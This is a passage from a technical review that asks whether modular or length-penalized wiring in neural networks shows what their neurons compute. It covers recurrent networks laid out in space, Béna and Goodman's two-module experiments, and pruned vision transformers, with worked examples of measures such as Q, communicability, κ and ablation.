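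Qian and colleagues tested their penalty on networks that had to apply a different nonlinear function to each of four inputs. The wiring separated into four channels, one for each input. A penalty on squared weights did not produce separate channels. In a simpler linear network, an L1 penalty gave sparse wiring without modules. When the task required mixing two of the inputs, the network mixed them in one layer and kept the channels separate in the others.

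The method worked less well with activation functions that level off for large inputs, and the training data it needed grew exponentially with the number of inputs. The inputs varied continuously, so the experiments did not test the rare, on-or-off features for which a length penalty can make sharing a connection worthwhile.

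## Recurrent networks laid out in space: tidier wiring, more mixed neurons

Most of the networks in the earlier sections pass signals forward from one layer to the next. In a recurrent neural network, the neurons of a hidden layer also send signals to each other, and often to themselves. The network receives input one time step at a time. At each step, every hidden neuron combines the new input with the hidden layer's activations from the previous step, so the network can retain information from earlier inputs.

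A connectivity diagram of such a network shows the rule for a single step, but the network's behaviour comes from applying that rule many times. Suppose a neuron's only connection is to itself, and it receives no further input. If the connection has a weight of 1, the neuron's activation stays the same. If the weight is 0.9, about 35% of the activation is left after ten steps and 0.5% after fifty. In the diagram, the two connections would look almost equally thick, although only the first provides a lasting memory.

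Two studies from 2023 trained recurrent networks with a penalty on wiring length and examined whether nearby neurons do the same thing. In the first, neighbouring neurons tended to serve the same tasks. In the second, the penalty made the wiring more modular, but the neurons' responses to two parts of a task became less separate.

### Twenty tasks on a grid of neurons

In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) used BIMT to train a single recurrent network on 20 simple tasks modelled on experiments with rodents and monkeys. The network has 53 inputs, 20 of which specify the task. The tasks fall into families that share subtasks, so an efficient network could devote a group of neurons to each subtask and reuse it in every task that needs it.

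The researchers arranged 400 hidden neurons in a square grid with sides of length 1 and measured distances along the grid lines. Training minimizes

total loss = prediction loss + λ × ( Σ |w| + Σ |b| + A × Σ d × |w| )

The first two sums are the ordinary L1 penalty on all weights and biases, and the last covers only the connections between hidden neurons. In the main experiment A was 1, so a weight of 1 has a penalty of 1.05 (leaving out λ) between neighbours and 2.9 between opposite corners of the grid. The penalty on the longest connection is less than three times that on a connection between neighbours, whereas in the formula tasks the ratio was about twenty. BIMT's swaps may be much of the reason related neurons ended up close together.

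After training, only about 100 of the 400 neurons were still important, and they were concentrated in the middle of the grid. The weights between hidden neurons fell off quickly with distance, but a second peak of fairly strong connections appeared at a distance of about 0.6, or twelve steps along the grid. Liu and colleagues think these connections probably run between modules. A reader of the diagram would most want to understand these long connections, but Liu and colleagues did not trace them or remove them to find out what they carry.

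BIMT also had lower error than L1 alone for a given number of active neurons or a given total length of wiring. The two methods did about equally well when the neurons were arranged in a line instead of a grid.

### Which tasks a neuron serves

Liu and colleagues grouped the neurons by function using task variance, a measure from earlier work by Yang and colleagues on the same tasks. A neuron's task variance for a given task is the variance of its activation across trials with different stimuli, calculated at each moment and averaged over the whole trial. For example, a neuron whose activation is 0 in half of the trials and 2 in the other half has a task variance of 1, while a neuron whose activation is 3 whatever the stimulus has a task variance of 0.

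Each neuron then has a list of 20 numbers, one for each task. The researchers normalized the lists to emphasize the pattern across tasks over the overall level, then clustered neurons with similar lists. One cluster might contain neurons whose activations vary in tasks 3, 7 and 12 but hardly in the others.

In the BIMT network, these clusters formed visible patches on the grid. Liu and colleagues checked this impression by measuring the share of isolated neurons, which have no member of their own cluster among their eight neighbours, and the average spatial size of the clusters. Both should be small if neurons with similar functions are close together.

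The measures need a baseline, because some neurons will have a matching neighbour by luck. For example, if 100 neurons from ten equal clusters filled a block of the grid at random, about 55% of the interior neurons would have at least one neighbour from their own cluster. The researchers shuffled the important neurons 10,000 times and recalculated both measures each time. The BIMT network scored significantly lower than its shuffled versions on both measures. Networks trained with L1 alone or without a penalty scored within the range of their shuffled versions.

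This is strong evidence that BIMT puts neurons with similar task profiles near each other, but much weaker evidence that it changes what the neurons do. The paper notes that ordinary recurrent networks trained on such tasks can also develop functional clusters. Rearranging an L1 network's neurons after training could therefore let it pass the test without changing any activations.

Task variance also shows only which tasks a neuron serves, not what it computes. In a memory task, one neuron might be active after a stimulus on the left, another after a stimulus on the right, and a third only at the end of the trial, when the network responds. All three could have the same task variances and belong to the same cluster. A neuron with a constant activation has a task variance of zero in every task, yet removing it could disturb every neuron it feeds. The paper reports no ablations, so a reader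 can label a patch "used in tasks 3, 7 and 12" but has no evidence about which answers would go wrong without it.

Another difficulty, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge, is that a network can solve all 20 tasks with self-connections alone. The diagram of such a network would show no lines between different hidden neurons, and its behaviour would depend on the weights into and out of the hidden layer and on how long each neuron held its activation. The BIMT network may well use its connections between neighbours, though the tasks do not require them.

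The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 84 harder tasks, which need connections among several neurons in each module. This time they arranged the neurons in a line, so the second measure became how far each cluster spread along it. BIMT again did significantly better than the shuffled versions on both measures, and its balance of accuracy and sparsity was similar to L1's. The spatial clustering is therefore not just a result of easy tasks, but it was still as unclear as before what the clusters compute.

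### A penalty that depends on the whole network

Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues (2023), in *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links*, studied a single task and examined which of its variables each neuron responds to. Their spatially embedded recurrent neural network (seRNN) has 100 hidden neurons at fixed, evenly spaced points in a three-dimensional box. Neurons never swap places. The penalty is

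λ × Σ | W ⊙ D ⊙ C |

where W contains the weights between hidden neurons, D the distances between them and C a quantity called communicability. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries, so the cost of each connection is its weight times its length times its communicability.

Communicability measures how easily a signal could spread from one neuron to another by all possible routes, including indirect ones. Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, explain how to calculate it. The first step is to divide each weight by the square root of s₁ × s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the total connection strengths of the two neurons it joins. This keeps a few very large weights from dominating. If A is the resulting table of scaled weights, then

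C = e^A = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

Here I is the identity matrix, which doesn't affect connections between different neurons. A contains the direct connections, A² adds up all two-step routes, A³ all three-step routes, and so on. The growing divisors make longer routes count for less.

In the six-neuron network from the first section, a bridge joins two triangles. If all weights are 1, the communicability of the bridge is about 0.38, and that of the connections inside the triangles is 0.57 or 0.64. Two neurons in the same triangle can also reach each other through the third, but the bridge is the only link between its two ends. For the same weight and length, the penalty on the bridge is therefore 33% to 40% smaller than the penalty on a connection inside a triangle.

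Distance thus raises the penalty on a link between remote groups, while communicability partly offsets this increase if the groups have no other link. A connection's penalty also depends on all the other connections in the network, so a reader can no longer calculate it from the connection's weight and length alone, as was possible with the penalties in earlier sections.

### More modular wiring, less separate responses

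The task, as Sheeran and colleagues describe it, has three stages. The network sees a goal at one of the four corners of a small grid for 20 time steps. The goal then disappears for ten steps. Finally, the network sees two options for 20 steps and has to pick the one closer to the goal.

Achterberg and colleagues trained 1,000 seRNNs and, for comparison, 1,000 networks with an ordinary L1 penalty. According to their 2022 preprint, the seRNNs were more modular, with a Cohen's d of 1.07, which means the group averages differed by 1.07 times the typical spread within a group. This difference is large, but the groups overlap. If both followed bell curves with the same spread, a randomly chosen seRNN would be more modular than a randomly chosen L1 network about 78% of the time.

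The researchers also measured how strongly each neuron's activity depended on the goal and how strongly it depended on the choice. If different neurons encode the goal and the choice, those that depend strongly on one will depend weakly on the other, and the two measures will have a strongly negative correlation. At the time of the decision, the correlation in the preprint was −0.303 for the L1 networks and −0.057 for the seRNNs. The seRNNs therefore separated the goal and the choice less, even though they were more modular. Someone who saw clear groups in a seRNN's diagram and guessed that one held the goal and another the choice would probably be wrong.

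A network can solve the task without any neuron mixing the two variables before the output. Suppose the goal is at the top right, and the options are to move left or up. Some neurons could give one point to each direction that leads towards the goal (right and up), and others could give one point to each available direction (left and up). The output adds the points, and "up" wins with two. This method works whenever exactly one of the options leads towards the goal.

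The separation may be weaker because of how signals enter and leave these networks. In the setup that Sheeran and colleagues describe, every hidden neuron receives the inputs and feeds the outputs, and the penalty applies only to connections between hidden neurons. The network can therefore combine the goal and the choice at any neuron without using a long connection. If it kept them in separate groups, combining them inside the hidden layer could require heavily penalized links between the groups. Researchers could test this explanation by feeding in the goal and the choice at opposite ends of the box.

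Goal information was also clustered in space early in the trial, but it later spread more widely through the network. If a reader labelled the cluster "goal area" because of its early activity, the label would become less accurate as the trial went on. The weights don't change during a trial, so the diagram doesn't show when the label stops being accurate.

These findings are compatible with the patches that Liu and colleagues found. A neuron's task variance can be high whether its activation follows the goal, the choice or both, so neighboring neurons can serve the same tasks while responding to different mixtures of variables.

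### What a correlation near zero means

The correlation of −0.057 doesn't imply that nearly every neuron in a seRNN responds to both variables. The table shows why, using four invented codes with four neurons each. The first number in each pair is a neuron's goal selectivity, and the second is its choice selectivity.

| Code | Selectivity of the four neurons | Correlation | Neurons that respond to both |
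|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1) | −1 | 0 |
| Independent, some silent | (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Independent, all mixed | (0.6, 0.6), (0.6, 0.4), (0.4, 0.6), (0.4, 0.4) | 0 | 4 |
| Trade-off, all mixed | (0.6, 0.4), (0.6, 0.4), (0.4, 0.6), (0.4, 0.6) | −1 | 4 |

A correlation of zero means that a neuron's goal selectivity does not help predict its choice selectivity. That can happen when one neuron in four responds to both goal and choice, or when all of them do. Even a correlation of −1 is possible when every neuron responds to both, because correlation ignores the average level of each selectivity. Measuring how many neurons are mixed would require counting those that respond appreciably to both variables.

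The published version of the study describes the seRNNs' code as mixed-selective and energetically efficient. The correlations support a more limited claim, that neurons more selective for the goal no longer tend to be less selective for the choice in seRNNs. That tendency was already weak in the L1 networks, where a correlation of −0.303 means that one kind of selectivity accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the other. The seRNNs therefore reduce a slight separation to almost none. The correlations also don't show that modularity causes the mixing, since the penalty could produce both independently.

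The result is not evidence of superposition either, because even if each of the four goals and four directions counts as a separate feature, the network has 100 neurons for only eight features.

### Wiring that reflects the penalty

Most later studies of spatially embedded networks have looked at the wiring and not at what the neurons encode. Sheeran and colleagues, for example, describe the connectivity of seRNNs as "readily interpretable", meaning that the penalty explains where the connections are. They don't claim that a reader can tell from the connections how the network solves its task.

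Their main measure is the entropy of the weights, which shows how evenly a network spreads its total weight over its connections. By the standard formula, four connections with equal weights have an entropy of 2 bits. If one connection has 97% of the weight and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. The more modular a seRNN was, the lower its entropy, whereas modular L1 networks had high entropy. Many arrangements can produce a high modularity score, and the seRNN penalty seems to restrict training to a small set of them.

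Sheeran and colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained on the goal-and-choice task and in spiking networks trained to recognize spoken digits. Neurons in spiking networks communicate in brief pulses, as real neurons do. They concluded that the constraints, not the task or the type of neuron, determine the overall structure of the wiring. This result is useful for neuroscience, but it also suggests a limit on reading computations from wiring diagrams. If choosing a corner and recognizing a spoken digit lead to the same kind of neat wiring, we can learn little about either computation from the neatness itself.

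They also calculated the eigenvalues of the weights, which describe how patterns of activity change from step to step. In a simplified linear network, a pattern with an eigenvalue of 0.9 keeps its shape and shrinks to 90% of its size at each step. A pattern with a complex eigenvalue oscillates. As the penalty got stronger, the seRNNs' eigenvalues became real, probably because the distance between two neurons is the same in both directions, which makes the weights in the two directions more alike. Eigenvalues show what kinds of memory and rhythm a network can produce, but not whether a lasting pattern represents the goal, the choice or something else.

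The penalty's effect on modularity also depends on network size. In *Paying the Price for Reach*, Aslan and Nitschke trained networks of 50, 100 and 200 neurons with the seRNN penalty. Under weak penalties, the smallest networks had a modularity Q of about 0.26, significantly higher than the larger ones. In the larger networks, Q rose with the penalty, but only to between 0.15 and 0.18, which is low for a network with well-defined groups. Aslan and Nitschke call this rise the formation of "functional clusters", but they measured only accuracy and wiring, so nobody knows whether the clusters had different functions.

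The task would have been a good one for studying the neurons' code. The network sees a season and then, after a delay, a food colour, and must decide whether to eat. Yellow is always safe, and each season has one other safe colour, such as red in autumn and blue in winter. If every neuron responded only to the season or only to the colour at the end of the trial, the evidence for eating would be a season score plus a colour score. Autumn with red and winter with blue would each need a higher total than autumn with blue or winter with red. But both pairs use the same four scores, so their combined totals are equal and no set of scores can meet this requirement.

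A network that gets all these cases right must therefore have some neurons that respond to combinations of season and colour, whereas pure neurons would be enough for the goal-and-choice task. Researchers could use the foraging task to find out where the mixed neurons are, whether a length penalty makes them more common, and which decisions fail without them.

*Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues, 2026) replaced the regular box with the positions of real neurons in a mouse's visual cortex. Some versions also based their starting weights on how those neurons' activity had varied together. The paper compared eleven versions on three tasks, including a goal-and-choice task like the one for the original seRNNs. The most relevant results here come from three versions with the same neuron positions.

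| Starting weights | Penalty | Modularity | Accuracy on the goal-and-choice task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Distance and communicability | Strong (Q about 0.4 to 0.5) | 62.8% |
| From mouse activity | Distance and communicability | Strong (Q about 0.4 to 0.5) | 91.7% |
| From mouse activity | Distance, plus a match to the mouse's communicability | Much weaker | 98.5% |

The first two versions had similar modularity but very different accuracy, and the most accurate version was much less modular. Shakiba and colleagues conclude that structured wiring and modular wiring are related but distinct, and that neither modularity nor a small-world layout (dense local groups with short routes between them) is necessary for success. So a diagram with clear groups is not even a reliable sign that a network has learned its task. The results concern accuracy and wiring, so they do not show whether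 the two successful versions used the same procedure.

### Studies that also recorded activity

Two studies of networks shaped like the primate cortex also examined activity, but only on a large scale. *Cortically-Embedded RNNs for integration of cortex-wide neuroscience data* (Sevenster, Thrivikraman and colleagues, 2025) placed its networks' units at the centres of areas in the macaque or human cortex. Signals entered only through primary sensory areas and left only through an area that controls eye movements, so the network had to carry information across the cortex. This avoids the shortcut in seRNNs, where every neuron receives the input directly.

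Sevenster and colleagues' networks learned many tasks, and during memory delays the activity was spread over areas far from the primary sensory ones. But each unit stands for a whole population of neurons, and the researchers compared its activity with known brain networks instead of testing which task variables it encoded. The study therefore shows where activity occurs but not what it represents. The wiring also depended on the exact form of the penalty. Connection strength fell exponentially with distance, as in real brains, when the penalty was based on squared weights, but not when it was based on absolute weights, as in the seRNN.

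In *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, Beyh, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained networks on a memory task and compared them with brain scans of people doing a different memory task. Each of the 100 units stood for one region of the left hemisphere. The researchers reduced each network's activity to its five main patterns and tested whether these predicted the scans better than five random patterns did. Only networks with a penalty based on the brain's geometry did better than chance.

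Beyh and colleagues also followed these networks through training. The weights quickly came to resemble the brain's geometry, then moved partly away from it as the networks learned the task. The similarity to the geometry was the same, about 0.25, at one early point and one late point. The score for predicting brain activity was about 1.5 at the early point, which was no better than chance, and 6.3 at the late one. A single number for how well the wiring fits the space can therefore stay the same while the activity changes greatly. The individual weights differed between the two points, so this is not a case of identical diagrams producing different activity. They did not examine which variables individual units responded to.

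*Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* comes closest to linking a neuron's position with its role. Distance has drawbacks in its networks, but it is also useful for timing because signals take longer to travel further. Training moves the neurons to where their delays help most. The networks have 128 hidden spiking neurons and learn to recognize spoken digits from 700 inputs, each covering a narrow band of sound frequencies.

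After training, the researchers could accurately predict a hidden neuron's position from its input weights. They also measured which hidden neurons became active just after each input did, and plotted the average position of this activity. Inputs for similar frequencies drove activity in similar places, and these places formed a continuous path through the network. The activity began near the centre, where delays are short, and moved outwards during the trial. Because these measurements come from running the network, they give information about its code, showing where each frequency has its effect.

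The map shows how sounds enter the hidden layer but not how the network uses their frequencies to recognize digits. When the researchers removed neurons, networks with learned positions were not significantly more or less robust than networks without a spatial layout. At the strongest L1 penalty, networks without an additional penalty for distance could lose all their recurrent connections and remain just as accurate, so any pattern in those connections would not have explained how the networks recognized digits.

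The researchers write that the precise roles of groups of nearby neurons "remain unclear", and suspect the task is too simple to reveal them. They suggest using tasks made of separate parts, like those of Béna and Goodman, where an experimenter knows in advance which sub-task each group might perform.

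## Two modules joined by a few connections: how sparse before each does its own job?

A length penalty changes a network's wiring and its computation at the same time, so it is hard to tell whether modular wiring alone leads to separate functions. Béna and Goodman tested this without a penalty. They built networks from two groups of neurons, fixed the number of connections between the groups before training, and then measured whether each group did its own part of the task.

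### A task that needs one bit from each side

Each module is a small recurrent network in which every neuron connects to every other. Between the modules, only a fraction p of the possible connections exists in each direction. In the main experiment, each module has 25 neurons and receives an image of one handwritten digit. The network runs for two to five time steps so that the modules can exchange signals.

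The network has to name one of the two digits, depending on their parity (whether each is even or odd). If the parities match, the answer is the first digit, so for 2 and 8 it is 2. If they differ, the answer is the second digit, so for 0 and 3 it is 3. The networks also learn the reverse rule, which keeps the two digits equally important in training. Each module has its own output layer, and the network takes its answer from the module with the highest single score.

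Each module can recognize its own digit without help and lacks only the parity of the other digit, which is one bit. In an efficient network, each module would therefore recognize one digit and send one bit. The design also favors specialization, because each module has information only about its own digit until the two exchange signals. Only the connections between them can make them less specialized.

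### How Q depends on the connections between modules

Q is the share of connections that fall inside groups, minus the share one would expect by chance. Each module here has 25 × 25 = 625 internal connections, including each neuron's connection to itself, and another 625p connections run from each module to the other. The share inside modules is therefore 1 / (1 + p). Because the modules are the same size, joining the connection ends at random would put half of the connections inside modules. This gives

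Q = 1 / (1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

If p is 0.1, for example, Q is 0.9 / 2.2, or about 0.41. The table also shows how many connections the same values of p allow between larger modules.

| p | Q | Connections each way, 25 neurons per module | Connections each way, 100 neurons per module |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 625 | 10,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | about 156 | 2,500 |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | about 62 | 1,000 |
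| 0.01 | 0.490 | about 6 | 100 |
| 0.0016 | 0.498 | 1 | 16 |

Q hardly changes near its ceiling of 0.5. Cutting the connections between the modules from 62 to 6 raises it by only 0.08, and cutting them from 6 to 1 raises it by less than 0.01. Q also doesn't account for the size of the modules. At a Q of 0.49, small modules have about six connections each way, while modules of 100 neurons have a hundred, which can carry far more information.

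### Three measures of specialization

Béna and Goodman measured specialization by probing, ablation and correlation. Each method gives a value for how closely a module's activity relates to each digit, rescaled to run from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect relation). A module's score is its value for the first digit minus its value for the second. The network's specialization is half the gap between the two modules' scores.

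Suppose a probe can identify the first module's own digit 91% of the time and the other digit 28% of the time. Guessing would give 10%, so the rescaled values are 0.9 and 0.2, and the module's score is their difference, 0.7. If the second module is the mirror image, its score is −0.7, and the network's specialization is 0.7. Specialization would be zero if both modules held perfect information about both digits or if neither module held any.

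To probe a module, the researchers freeze the trained network and train a separate classifier to identify a digit from that module's activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a probe can pick up information that later steps never use. A module with unused traces of the other digit would therefore look less specialized than it is.

The ablation test uses a new output layer, trained to identify both digits from both modules. One module is then blanked out to measure how much accuracy falls for each digit. This shows which module the new layer depends on, but the original network may depend on the modules differently. Redundancy between the modules could also hide what each one does.

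*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) reports a case of misleading ablation in a small network that played the arcade game Space Invaders. Removing one particular neuron hardly changed the game score, but cutting only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. When Fakhar and Hilgetag removed neurons in many different combinations and averaged the effects, the same neuron was the most influential. Two modules have only four combinations to test. If both modules together and each alone reached 100% accuracy, and guessing gave 10%, each module would get 45 percentage points of credit under this kind of averaging, but none if the modules were removed one at a time.

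To measure correlation, the researchers keep one digit the same, vary the other, and check how similar the module's activity remains. This shows how much of the activity a digit accounts for, which can differ greatly from how well the module computes it. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to report an easy property and a hard property of its input. It reported both perfectly on new inputs, but the easy property explained over 50% of the variation in its last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5%. A module that handled both digits reliably could similarly look specialized if one digit dominated its activity.

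Probing can thus underestimate specialization, and correlation can overestimate it. In Béna and Goodman's networks, all three measures showed similar trends, so a flaw in one of them is unlikely to explain the result.

Measures do not always agree so well. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) divided a layer of an image classifier into four modules and measured how much information an image's class gives about which module is most active, on a scale from 0 to about 1.39. Ordinary training gave 0.036, and a penalty that concentrated the weights inside modules gave only 0.049. Making the modules compete, so that only one was active for each image, gave 0.649.

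The ranking changed when Rossigneux and Haroun removed modules. In the network with concentrated weights, accuracy fell by 21.9 percentage points more on the classes that a module usually handled than on other classes, compared with 11.0 points more for the competing modules. The two figures are hard to compare because the classes were spread much less evenly over the modules in the network with concentrated weights. Still, a researcher who used only one of these tests could easily have ranked the two approaches wrongly.

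### Weak specialization until the connections almost disappear

A Q above 0.4 usually indicates a clearly modular network. Béna and Goodman found only weak specialization at that level, even though each module received its own digit and needed just one bit from the other. All three measures of specialization rose sharply only as Q approached 0.5. A diagram of the network with a Q of 0.41 would show two dense clusters with relatively few lines between them, but labelling each cluster with its own digit would be largely wrong.

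One likely reason for such an extreme threshold is that nothing in training stops the modules from exchanging more information than they need. A connection carries a continuous value, so even a single one could in principle distinguish all ten digits instead of just odd from even. The task may also contribute, because it requires so little communication. Modules that had to exchange more might specialize at a lower Q.

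Accuracy rose with the number of connections between the modules and was only about 60% at the sparsest settings. A network that recognized both digits perfectly but chose between them at random would be right 55% of the time, because it would always be right when the digits are the same, which happens in one pair out of ten, and would be right half the time otherwise. The modules therefore specialized most in networks that had barely learned to combine their results.

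### Conditions that help modules specialize

Béna and Goodman also varied the data, the size of the modules and the paths into and out of them. When the two digits were often the same, the modules did not specialize, because knowing one digit revealed a lot about the other. Specialization was stronger when each module received letters from a different set. Recognizing one set helps less with recognizing another, so a module gains less from handling both.

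Dorrell and colleagues offer a more precise idea of what makes inputs separable. They trained energy-efficient networks to report which region of an image contained a lit pixel and where in that region it was. When the two answers were independent, each neuron specialized in one of them. When the researchers removed extreme combinations of the answers from the data, neurons mixed the two answers. Neurons mixed them less when the answers were equally dependent but all the extreme combinations remained. If the same holds for whole modules, rare combinations of digits could matter more than how often the digits match. Béna and Goodman did not vary these two factors separately.

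Scarce resources also encouraged specialization, but which resource mattered most depended on the inputs. When each module received its own digit, the number of connections between modules had the largest effect, since a module could get information about the other digit only through them. When both modules received both digits, specialization was weaker and depended mainly on module size. It appeared once a module had too few neurons to recognize both digits by itself.

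Adding a layer of only five neurons before the output also increased specialization, as did giving the modules a shared output layer. With separate output layers, one module often made all the decisions, so it had to recognize both digits and scored as unspecialized. As Béna and Goodman point out, one could see this as a different division of labour, in which one module decides and the other supplies context. Their measures cannot detect it because they test only for specialization in digits. A low score therefore rules out only the expected division of labour.

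Groups of neurons can also specialize without the modular wiring used in these experiments. In *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025) trained a recurrent network to remember two independent bits. They divided its neurons into two equal groups and penalized information shared between the groups' activity. Each group came to hold mainly one of the bits. A score from 0 to 1 measured how differently the groups' activity tracked the two outputs. It averaged 0.62 with the penalty and 0.07 without it. All 20 networks learned the task with or without the penalty.

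The wiring was much less clearly divided than the activity, with a Q of only about 0.11. During training, the groups' functions separated before their connections did. Someone looking only for clusters in the diagram could therefore miss a real division of labour. Together with Béna and Goodman's results, this means modular wiring is neither sufficient nor necessary for separate functions.

### Specialization that changes from step to step

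Béna and Goodman also measured specialization at each time step, in networks whose modules had separate inputs and a shared output layer. When the images stayed the same throughout and the modules had many connections, specialization dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate, then stayed level. The researchers reason that all the information was available from the start, so the modules gained little from further exchange.

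This pattern changed when the images contained new noise at every step. Each step then provided fresh evidence about the digits, so the modules could benefit from further communication. In highly connected networks, specialization kept falling after the initial drop, especially when there was a lot of noise.

In a third experiment, each module received only noise until its digit appeared at a random time. Neither module was specialized at first. When the first digit appeared, both modules began to specialize in it, even though one was still receiving only noise. Once both digits were present, each module specialized in its own, but this specialization later declined. These changes were faster in networks with more connections.

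The same diagram has to represent all these stages. The label "recognizes the second digit" might be right for a module at one time step and wrong a step earlier, when the module's activity mostly reflected the first digit. As with the spatially embedded networks, a reader needs recordings from several time steps to know when a label applies.

### What the threshold means for length penalties

Béna and Goodman conclude that people who find modular structure in a brain or an artificial network should not assume that the modules have specialized functions. Their evidence is strong because the conditions were favourable. The task split neatly into two parts, the modules received separate inputs, and the experimenters knew where the boundary was. Someone reading the diagram of a network trained with a length penalty usually has none of these advantages.

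The same results support using strong length penalties. Modules specialized when the connections between them were scarce enough, and small modules encouraged specialization. A strong penalty can create both conditions, because it leaves few active neurons and removes most long connections. In BIMT's independence task, no visible paths connected the two parts, and each part had its own function. A weaker penalty might produce a diagram that looks nearly as tidy but still has enough connections for the functions to mix.

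The number of connections between groups, and how much information those connections carry, would be a better guide than a target Q near 0.5. That value is the maximum for two groups, but networks with more groups can exceed it. BIMT's independence network had an average Q of 0.58, which is possible only with more than two groups.

Even a fully specialized module may be hard to understand. We can know that 25 densely connected neurons recognize the second digit without knowing how they do it. The few connections that remain between specialized modules may also each carry several features, since in the network solved by hand, a heavy penalty on a long connection could favour sharing it.

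Béna and Goodman acknowledge that Q may not be the best measure of structural modularity, and they did not systematically test alternatives. Their networks were small, their tasks were simple, and they used only one learning method. They note that this simplicity could have prevented specialization. They also looked for functions only in the two modules they had built, so they could have missed a specialized group of neurons spread across both.

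Because they set the wiring by hand, their experiments cannot show whether a wiring cost alone would produce modules. They point out that two earlier studies used more than a wiring cost. In BIMT, Liu and colleagues also swapped neurons, because gradient descent can get stuck while long connections remain, and the seRNN penalty also includes communicability. BIMT needed the swaps more for its tidy layout than for its modularity, since L1 alone accounted for most of the increase in Q on the formula tasks. Clune and colleagues' evolved networks also became modular with only a cost on connections.

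## Pruned and clustered image models: modular weights, circuits no simpler

Béna and Goodman's modules had as few as 25 neurons each, and most of the length-penalized networks in the earlier sections were also small. Researchers have also tested whether modular wiring makes the computation simpler in larger image models, but they produced the wiring by pruning or clusterability training, which don't give neurons positions or penalize connection length. Pruning removes the least useful weights from a trained network. Clusterability training assigns neurons to groups in advance and rewards the network for keeping its weights inside them.

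We can use results from these methods to test whether sparse, modular weights are good evidence of a simple computation. They don't show how a length penalty would change what a large model computes, because pruning starts from a solution that training has already found. A length penalty acts throughout training and can lead the network to a different solution, as BIMT seems to have done for permutations.

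### Pruning a vision transformer

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) studies DeiT-III, a vision transformer that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes pieces of text. DeiT-III processes the patches in 12 blocks, each with an attention step and a small two-layer network called an MLP.

The main pruning method, Wanda, scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical strength of the activation it carries. For every receiving neuron, it sets the lowest-scoring weights to zero. Zhang removed 70% of the weights in some versions and 90% in others, then trained the remaining weights a little longer to recover accuracy. This fine-tuning trained some versions on the correct labels and others to match the original model's outputs (distillation).

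Fine-tuning changes a network even without pruning, so Zhang also fine-tuned an unpruned copy on the labels. Its accuracy fell from 83.7% to 81.6%. The version with 70% of its weights removed reached 80.4%, so most of its drop in accuracy came from fine-tuning rather than pruning. With 90% removed, accuracy was only 61.5%.

### Modularity compared with shuffled weights

Zhang measured modularity with a method from *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021). A program divides the neurons of each MLP into 12 groups, with as little connection weight as possible between groups. The "cut" is the sum, over all groups, of the share of each group's connection weight that leaves the group. In the six-neuron network from the first section, a bridge joins two triangles. Each triangle has seven connection ends, one of which belongs to the bridge, so the cut is 1/7 + 1/7,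 or about 0.29.

Sparse networks are easier to divide, even when their connections are random. Zhang therefore shuffled each network's weights into random positions 20 times and divided the copies the same way. The modularity gap is the copies' average cut minus the real network's cut. If shuffled copies of the six-neuron network had an average cut of 0.79, its gap would be 0.5.

The gap was 0.27 both in the original model and after fine-tuning alone. It rose to 0.54 with 70% of the weights removed and 1.03 with 90% removed. The cut varied by only about 0.002 between shuffles, so these increases are far too large to be chance. The increases depend mostly on which weights are missing, since the gap at 70% was only 0.33 when Zhang shuffled the surviving weights and left the zeros in place.

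The pruned model is still far from splitting into 12 separate parts. Dividing the gap by 12 shows that, for an average group in the original model, the share of weight leaving the group is about 2 percentage points lower than in a shuffled copy. This difference grows to 4.5 points with 70% pruning and about 9 points with 90%. Pruning also produced more tiny groups: about 40% of the groups in the pruned models contained less than 1% of their MLP's neurons, compared with 20% in the original. One of the 12 MLPs became no more modular with 70% pruning.

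Earlier work on small networks found a similar result. In *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular*, Filan, Hod and colleagues (2020) reported that pruned networks were often easier to divide than all 320 of their shuffled copies, but "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

### Finding the circuit for one class

To test whether the computation had also become simpler, Zhang looked for class circuits. The circuit for "American alligator", for example, reproduces the model's decisions about whether a photograph shows one. Its nodes can be MLP neurons or values that pass into and out of each attention step and MLP. The model has 74,160 such nodes.

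A program learns which nodes to keep by minimizing the circuit's errors plus a small penalty for each node. Errors are measured against the model's own decision, not the correct label. A circuit trained on the labels could score better by correcting the model's mistakes, but it would then describe a computation that the model doesn't perform.

The program uses mean ablation, which replaces the activation of every node outside the circuit with that node's average over many images. The average contains no information about the current image, but it keeps the later layers' activations closer to their usual range than a zero would.

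Removing nodes from a transformer can make a circuit look better than it is, because LayerNorm steps divide activations by their overall spread, and removing nodes can shrink that spread. Suppose ten nodes each add 1 to the evidence for a class and the spread is 5, so the evidence after LayerNorm is 2. A circuit that keeps only two of these nodes has evidence of 2 before LayerNorm. If the spread has fallen to 1, the evidence is still 2 afterward, the same as with all ten nodes. Zhang's LayerNorm clamp prevents this by never dividing by less than the spread in the full model, so the two nodes' evidence becomes 2/5, or 0.4.

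Circuits must also be equally accurate before their sizes are comparable, since a program can always get a smaller circuit by accepting more errors. Zhang measured how well each circuit matched its model with Cohen's κ (kappa):

κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The correction for chance matters because the heavily pruned models rarely choose some classes. If a model chooses "alligator" for 10 of 100 images, a circuit that never chooses it still agrees with the model on 90 images, but its κ is 0. For each class, Zhang set the target at the lowest κ among the compared models' circuits, then trimmed every circuit to the smallest size that still reached it. The average target was 0.69.

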